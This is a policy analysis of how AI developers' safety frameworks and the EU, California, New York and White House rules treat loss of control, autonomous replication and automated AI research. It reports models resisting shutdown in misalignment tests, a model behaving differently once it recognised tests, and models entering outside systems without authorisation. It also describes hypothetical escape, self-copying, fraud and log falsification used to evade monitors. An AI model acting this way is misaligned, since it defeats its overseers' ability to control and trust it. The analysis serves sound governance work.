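Meta had to adapt its method to a risk with no human attacker. Many of the disasters that an uncontrolled model might cause may be impossible to foresee, so Meta asks which means of control would have to fail first instead of trying to trace every disaster. It currently concentrates on two, the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and the ability to monitor the model during use. Meta assumes that if people permanently lost control of a powerful system, the system would eventually stop performing as intended, with catastrophic results. It can therefore set a threshold without describing exactly how the catastrophe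 would happen.

### An AI research threshold inside loss of control

Meta treats AI research as a way that evaluation could fail. In its scenario, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them. OpenAI gives much the same reason for its Critical level of self-improvement.

Meta tests for this in two stages. A model reaches an initial checkpoint if it can consistently complete software engineering tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If it reaches none of the loss-of-control checkpoints, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches the initial checkpoint, Meta examines whether it can do research tasks typical of a senior research engineer who improves AI capabilities at Meta, or whether AI progress is substantially accelerating. A model that could substantially contribute to the scenario then needs further threat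 modelling and a safety case, which Meta uses to decide whether the risk is High or Critical.

Meta has therefore had an AI research threshold since April 2026, although it does not present AI research as a separate category. A model would probably cross this threshold later than OpenAI's High threshold, which only requires it to match a capable mid-career assistant. It would probably cross it earlier than the thresholds for replacing a whole research staff, because a model can do a senior engineer's typical tasks while people still choose the projects and combine the results.

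Unlike Google DeepMind, Meta also defines "substantially accelerating". Models have to saturate new benchmarks within six months of publication in several areas, such as mathematics, scientific knowledge and multi-step computer tasks. In each area, this has to happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks released within an 18-month period. For instance, if one mathematics benchmark appeared in January and another in September, models would have to saturate the first by July and the second by the following March.

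Outsiders can follow this measure because many benchmarks, and their publication dates, are public. But the result depends on how hard people make the benchmarks. Models that already score 80% on a test when it comes out may saturate it within six months at an ordinary rate of progress. If researchers respond to rapid progress by writing much harder tests, the measure could miss a real acceleration. The measure also can't show that AI did the research behind the improvement, because larger training runs could produce the same pattern. Meta describes the measure as reasonable for now, and the separate test of a senior engineer's work can also catch a model.

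For models that pass such checkpoints, Meta's examples of acceptable behaviour are a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty benchmark that xAI used in 2025, and at most 50% on a test of agentic misalignment, such as resisting shutdown. Combining these limits with a capability checkpoint avoids the main fault in xAI's rule, which applied the same honesty limit to models regardless of capability. But the limits are loose. If the MASK score is the share of questions on which the model does not lie, Meta would accept lies on up to 60% of them, more than xAI accepted.

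### Replication as an emerging risk

Replication appears in Meta's new framework only among "emerging" outcomes, which have no thresholds. Meta describes a model escaping containment by copying out its own weights, or by acquiring money and computing power, "including through autonomous replication". Meta thinks such outcomes deserve investigation now, but it leaves them out of the binding part of the framework because it considers the available tests "too nascent".

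This puts Meta close to OpenAI, which lists replication as a Research Category. Meta's reason is only partly convincing. AISI had published RepliBench, its test of replication skills, a year earlier. Meta can fairly say the measurements are incomplete, because nobody has a good test of how long the copies would survive. But Meta's AI research checkpoint is also a simple test of component skills, followed by more realistic tests when a model passes. Meta could use the same two stages for replication.

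The omission also leaves Meta's thresholds narrower than its definition of loss of control, which includes losing the ability to "contain, or shut down" a system. The thresholds cover only evaluation and monitoring, so they might catch a model that has to deceive Meta's monitors to escape, but would not catch one that criminals had stolen and allowed to copy itself.

### What Meta has found in its models

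Meta first applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta rated the loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower. It judged the model's software and research skills "too constrained" for the sustained, creative work that could speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it.

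The scores broadly support this. On AIRS-Bench, where 100 represents the best human result, Muse Spark scored 64.8, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 74 and 79. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, Muse Spark scored 15.8, GPT-5.4 18.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7 and Opus 4.6 52.0. Meta suspected that Gemini and Opus had memorized some winning solutions from their training data.

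The behavioural results are less reassuring. Muse Spark did well on MASK, with 89.1%, but scored 47.7% on agentic misalignment, just under the 50% limit. On the same test, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both scored 0%, and Gemini would have failed with 51.4%. Apollo Research also found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently strategic model could make a whole set of results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

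Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers an updated version of the model, gives the same rating for loss of control as before. But Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity before safeguards, which it had done for the first version.

On 12 October, Meta released two Muse Wonder models and described them as its most capable so far (*Muse Wonder*, 2026). *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta again assessed loss of control and rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta had trained the models on long-running tasks and tested them on extended software projects, so they may well have passed the two-hour checkpoint. If so, the important test is now the harder one, on a senior research engineer's work. Meta said at the release that a full report with additional safety evaluations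 would follow soon.

### G42, Cohere and Nvidia

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, sets thresholds only for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. In the text METR quotes, the company calls these "an initial list of potentially hazardous AI capabilities" that it will monitor, so it may add others.

G42's framework covers biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems for designing things such as proteins, as well as chatbots that give advice. The company concedes that there is "less prior research" on how to evaluate the design tools but says it is still critical to develop measures for them. It has not taken the same approach to autonomy. Meta, by contrast, gave the immaturity of the tests as its reason for not setting a threshold for replication.

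According to METR, Cohere, a Canadian developer, instead covers malicious uses, such as making malware and sexually exploiting children, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and illegally discriminatory results. Existing models can already cause many of these harms. METR says that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular fields of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes.

METR credits Cohere with measures to protect its weights and control deployment, but not with capability thresholds or conditions for halting development or deployment. Adding "autonomous replication" to Cohere's list of risks would change little by itself, because the company would also have to decide what level of ability was too dangerous and what it would do about it. The absence of those decisions also helps to explain why Cohere's framework scored lowest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison, which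 rewarded such decisions.

Nvidia's framework is closer to the others in the risks it covers, which METR lists as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and large-scale unlawful discrimination. When it assesses these risks, Nvidia considers a model's autonomy along with its capabilities and intended use.

Nvidia counts autonomy separately from capability, so it presumably uses the term to mean how freely a system can act in a given product. For example, a model that drafts payments for an accountant to approve is less autonomous than the same model when it sends the money itself. Rating the second product as riskier is reasonable, but a replication threshold concerns what a model could do if it escaped its developer's limits, and a low autonomy rating for the intended product doesn't show that. METR credits Nvidia with conditions for halting development but not with capability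 thresholds, so outsiders have no stated level of autonomy that would lead to a halt.

### Signatories without a framework

METR does not count IBM's summary of its governance practices or Samsung's policy for AI on its devices as a general framework for severe risks. Samsung's omission of AI research is easier to understand, since a model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to replace a research team. That still leaves open what Samsung should do about larger models that run on servers.

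Six other signatories had published no safety framework when METR compiled the list, no later than December 2025: Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Meta and G42, by contrast, kept their promise to publish a framework and chose to cover two risks, a choice that others can criticise. The six had not set thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks either, so their lack of autonomy thresholds is not evidence of how dangerous they think autonomy is.

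The signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the French summit in February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only days before it, which might explain why they missed the deadline. But Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time, and both had frameworks by the end of the year. Location doesn't fully explain the difference either. The Technology Innovation Institute and G42 are both in Abu Dhabi, and only G42 had published. METR's list of signatories that had not published included all three Chinese companies, but also Mistral, which is French, and Inflection, which is American.

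### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

When the Frontier Model Forum published its report on 18 June 2025, its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum found that consensus was emerging around three areas that "warrant inclusion" in safety frameworks: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour.

The Forum's third area includes systems that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions and systems that improve themselves rapidly, for example by fully automating AI research. It does not single out replication. The Forum worries that rapid self-improvement could leave people less time to deal with other risks and outpace the institutions that govern AI.

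Meta was the only Forum member whose framework left out autonomy and AI research entirely. The Forum accommodated Meta by stating that its members' frameworks all included risks in "two or more" of the three areas. Meta added the missing area in its 2026 framework. G42, Cohere, Nvidia, IBM, Samsung and the six signatories without a framework were not members at the time, so the consensus was only among large American developers.

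### Is the risk too speculative?

Meta's 2025 remark about "theoretical" risks and xAI's about "speculative" escape stories express the same doubt. Companies have limited safety staff, and work on imaginary dangers takes time away from real ones. The Forum likewise warns developers against becoming "overly speculative", but it also accepts that autonomous behaviour has no historical precedents and no established methods of assessment.

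It recommends including the area anyway, because an unlikely risk can still be credible, and a terrible enough outcome can justify preparing for a small chance of it. Suppose a company thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people and a 50% chance of causing one that kills 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 in the first case and 500 in the second. The less likely disaster deserves at least as much attention if the 1% is more than a guess, but companies that reject speculative risks doubt that it is.

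Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in November 2026 that they had reached an AI research threshold, which largely removed the doubt about whether AI could have this capability. Whether the capability will lead to a catastrophe remains uncertain, but the frameworks exist to prepare for that uncertainty. The evidence on replication is less complete, which is a reason to make a replication threshold provisional, as Magic did with its illustrative levels, and to revise it as tests improve.

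### Harm that arrives through other risks

Automated research does much of its harm by making other risks worse, so a company that already tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks might consider a separate threshold redundant. Meta's 2025 framework reflected this view by counting research ability only when it increased another risk.

The weakness of this argument is that faster research leaves less time to test models and build safeguards. Suppose a company tests for biological risk every six months and needs four months to build safeguards. At the normal pace, its models take a year to go from harmless to dangerous in biology, so the company runs at least one test during that year and probably has some time to prepare. If automated research makes progress five times as fast, the same change takes about ten weeks. A model could become dangerous between two tests, and the safeguards would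 be late even if the company noticed at once. An AI research threshold gives the company a reason to test more often and build safeguards earlier, which a biological threshold can't do until a model is close to it.

Meta's new framework makes nearly the same point, since in its scenario for AI research, new abilities outpace the company's tests. Meta still accounts for the harm that research ability might cause through weapons and hacking, but it now treats losing the ability to test as a separate danger.

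For replication, the argument is stronger when a developer's list of other risks is broad. Meta's thresholds for hacking and large-scale fraud cover two ways in which a replicating model might support itself. G42's list includes cybersecurity but has no separate category for fraud, so a model that funded itself through scams could fall outside it. Even Meta's thresholds depend on how much damage a model helps to cause, and a population of copies could grow for some time before causing enough damage to reach them.

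### Developers behind the frontier

A smaller developer could argue that its models are too weak for these thresholds to matter. If the best models in the world can't yet automate research, a model a year behind them can't either, and a company with few safety staff should assign them to other work. Frameworks often make a similar allowance for less capable models. In 2025, Meta defined frontier AI as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Its current definition includes models likely to be more capable than the best available in one of its risk areas, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Many smaller developers would have no models that meet either condition.

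This is a good reason for a small company to do less testing than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it justifies having no AI research threshold only as long as the company stays behind. A developer twelve months behind will catch up in a year if automated research lets it progress twice as fast as the leaders. It might also catch up by using a rival's model for its research, in which case tests of its own models would give no warning.

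The argument is weaker still for replication, because that danger depends on what a model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. A model that can run a profitable fraud and keep itself running on rented servers is no safer because a better model exists. A developer that publishes its model's weights has another reason to test before release, because it can't withdraw them afterwards.

Developers can prepare for either risk with little work. METR has drafted an example safety framework for developers that have not reached the frontier, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. In 2024, Magic tied its preparations to a score on general coding tests. Cohere or Mistral could similarly promise to begin testing for replication and research ability once its models reach the scores at which the leading developers became concerned. Until then, the company would have to do little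 more than run benchmarks that most developers already use to advertise their models.

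## What European and American rules require

The Seoul commitments let each company decide which risks its safety framework covers, but developers that follow the European Union's later code of practice must set capability thresholds for loss of control. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds. Neither the European Union nor California requires a separate threshold for autonomous replication or AI research.

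### Loss of control in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning serious risks to the public that are specific to such models. Independent experts wrote a code of practice on how to do this, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code.

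A company that follows the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the company must also look for other systemic risks.

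The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include self-replication, self-improvement, "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems", deception, and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The Code separately lists automating AI research among the abilities that can give rise to systemic risk.

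A company that follows the chapter therefore can't leave out loss of control as too theoretical, which was roughly Meta's position in 2025. Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that no one can yet fully assess with the available data.

Replication and AI research are easier to leave out. Loss of control "may emerge" from them, so a company could concentrate on deception instead. For example, Google DeepMind's levels for models that evade oversight might serve as its thresholds for loss of control without covering a model that openly rents servers and copies itself onto them. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, could object that the company had ignored a listed cause, but the Code does not require a separate threshold for each one.

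Loss of control is also only part of what worries developers about automated research. An obedient model could let one company get far ahead of its rivals while the company's staff remained in control of the model. The Code addresses this danger less directly, by including concentration of power among the examples a company should draw on when it looks for further risks.

### Measurable tiers

For each of the four required risks, a company must define "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. For any other risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

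Suppose a company bases its tiers for loss of control partly on replication. At the first tier, a model can rent a server and install a copy of itself if given the weights. At the second, it can get the weights out of a protected system. At the third, it can keep its copies running for a month while people try to remove them. If the company's best model is at the second tier, the company must say which safeguards the third tier would require and estimate when one of its models will reach that tier. The estimate could be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a 20% chance by June and a 60% chance by December.

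The company must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may understate a model's ability, the model may improve after testing, and safeguards may fail. It must explain why using its tiers in this way keeps the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that most voluntary frameworks lacked this kind of reasoning.

Several existing thresholds would need changes to qualify as tiers. xAI's 2025 honesty rule would not have been enough alone, because the Code allows companies to use propensities only in addition to capabilities. Google DeepMind's acceleration level would probably need a figure or a test for "substantially". OpenAI set no binding threshold for replication because it considered the threat models immature, but that is not a valid reason to have no tiers for loss of control.

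Under the Code, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. This covers the company's own use, so the rule can apply to a model that does research in-house. But the full assessment and the report to the AI Office are due before a model goes on the market, so the Code is less clear about what a company must do if it builds a research model and never sells it.

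The AI Office should still learn a good deal about automated research from the reports. In each one, a company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The AI Office might learn that a model was leading a quarter of the company's research, even if the company had no threshold for that level of automation.

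Companies must also normally have independent evaluators test for each systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one they have already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. Under the Code, a model like GPT-6 Astra would normally need an outside assessment of loss of control, but the evaluators could meet that requirement by testing for deception without testing research ability.

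### Who signed and when the EU can enforce the rules

The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

Meta refused to sign the Code. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, it objected that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. Meta must still comply with the Act and, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, show its compliance by other means. Meta would struggle to argue that replication is irrelevant, because the Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks that deserve attention.

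Cohere, IBM and Mistral AI are also on the Commission's list. The safety chapter is optional for companies that neither build nor plan to build models with systemic risk, and the list does not show whether these three accepted it. If Mistral accepted it, the company agreed to write the kind of framework it had promised in Seoul but had not published by December 2025. The other ten Seoul signatories, including Nvidia, G42, Naver and Magic, are not on the list.

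The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to the announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office could enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for existing ones. On that timetable, the AI Office can already act on models released in late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder, if the companies offer them in Europe.

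### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed into law in September 2025, imposes its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how the company sets and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must be doing one of three things:

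- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by fraud
- evading the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 sets far lower thresholds for catastrophic risk than OpenAI sets for its Tracked Categories. OpenAI's threshold for damage is more than a hundred times California's. A risk that OpenAI considers too small to track could therefore still be catastrophic under SB 53.

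SB 53 does not mention replication, but a model that escaped and supported itself through fraud would fit the second and third descriptions. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident would be harder to meet. Even if a court treated a year of separate email frauds as one incident, METR's estimate of what rogue agents could earn from them is below $1 billion.

Automated AI research does not appear in SB 53's definitions or among the subjects that a framework must cover. A company whose models doubled the pace of its research would need a threshold for this only if it could foresee a path from faster research to a catastrophic incident. For example, a research model might corrupt the training of its successor, which then evades its developer's control and attacks a power grid. The law lets the company decide whether such a risk is foreseeable and material.

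### Internal use and incidents

SB 53 is more specific about the use of models inside a company, where they would do most of their research. A large developer must describe how it reviews a model's risks before using it extensively in-house, and how it manages catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

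A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Whether these rules cover a model that copies itself depends on how the model makes the copy.

If a model copies its weights to an outside server, the transfer itself counts as an incident only if someone is hurt or killed. But a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The developer would therefore probably have to report a model that falsified its logs to hide the copying, but might not have to report one that found an unguarded server and didn't try to hide what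 it did.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June came closer to covering replication and AI research. It would have required developers to test whether a model could evade control or help create another frontier model in a way that made serious harm more likely. It also treated the escape of a model's weights as a possible incident even if nobody was hurt. Hochul signed after agreeing to amendments that brought the law closer to California's, so the June wording does not reliably show what New York now requires.

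### What the law does to voluntary promises

SB 53 gives legal force to promises that companies had previously made only to the public. A large developer can face civil penalties if it breaks its published framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code also requires a changelog explaining how and why a framework has changed.

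These rules would have made it harder for a company to drop a replication threshold without saying so, but they do not require a good reason. A footnote like the one Google DeepMind used in 2025 might still be enough, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for a justification.

Binding rules also give companies a reason to separate legal obligations from voluntary goals. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses legal requirements that differ from it in separate compliance frameworks. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems. An accident that injured 60 people could meet California's definition of the term but fall far short of Anthropic's.

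On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code. It names the same four risks that the Code requires: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Legal requirements have thus led OpenAI to cover manipulation and loss of control, which are not Tracked Categories in its voluntary Preparedness Framework and have no binding thresholds there.

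The announcement does not list AI self-improvement as a separate area. OpenAI still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law, so the framework's self-improvement thresholds continue to apply. But if a court or regulator looked only at the compliance document, OpenAI's duties on AI research would depend largely on how much of that subject the company had included under loss of control.

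Comparing the Code's four risks with other developers' voluntary frameworks shows what compliance would add. The table uses the risks METR listed for each framework in December 2025.

| Developer | EU safety chapter | Required EU risks that its voluntary framework did not cover separately |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Loss of control, manipulation |
| Anthropic | Signed | Loss of control, manipulation |
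| Google | Signed | None |
| Microsoft | Signed | Manipulation, and loss of control except through Advanced Autonomy |
| OpenAI | Signed | Loss of control, manipulation, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| xAI | Signed | Manipulation |
| Meta | Refused | Loss of control, manipulation, radiological and nuclear weapons |

Some of these gaps have since closed. Anthropic added its threshold for misaligned systems in February 2026, and Meta, which had not signed the Code, added loss of control in April. xAI's June framework has the same four main risks as the Code. It took effect about a month before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules for new models, although the timing does not prove that the Code was the reason.

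The Code may also explain why xAI mentions risk tiers in that framework without publishing them. A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, so European officials may be able to read the unpublished tiers.

Amazon has the most to add to meet the Code's requirements. Its voluntary framework covers models that fully automate AI research, but does not separately address models that deceive their developer or resist being shut down. By signing the Code, Amazon agreed to set measurable tiers for loss of control, either in that framework or in another document.

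### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the EU Code, did not take part.

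The two-page accord calls for four layers of control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The monitoring should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

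The wording on unintended access followed several incidents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar failures.

That wording is the closest the accord comes to addressing autonomous replication. It would clearly apply to a model that broke into another computer to install a copy of itself. It is less clear whether the wording would apply to a model that opened an account with a cloud provider and paid the bills, since the provider would have given it access. The accord does not mention AI research, and a model that speeds up its developer's research is using the company's systems as intended.

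The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and the companies accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law. It originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the White House announced some that it had agreed with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim for its board committee to have met to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

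The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the controls should monitor "the alignment of models around critical areas" and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. The reported terms do not name autonomous replication or AI research among those areas. Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether they cover the right risks. Nvidia, which has no threshold for replication or AI research, could therefore meet the January deadline without adding one.
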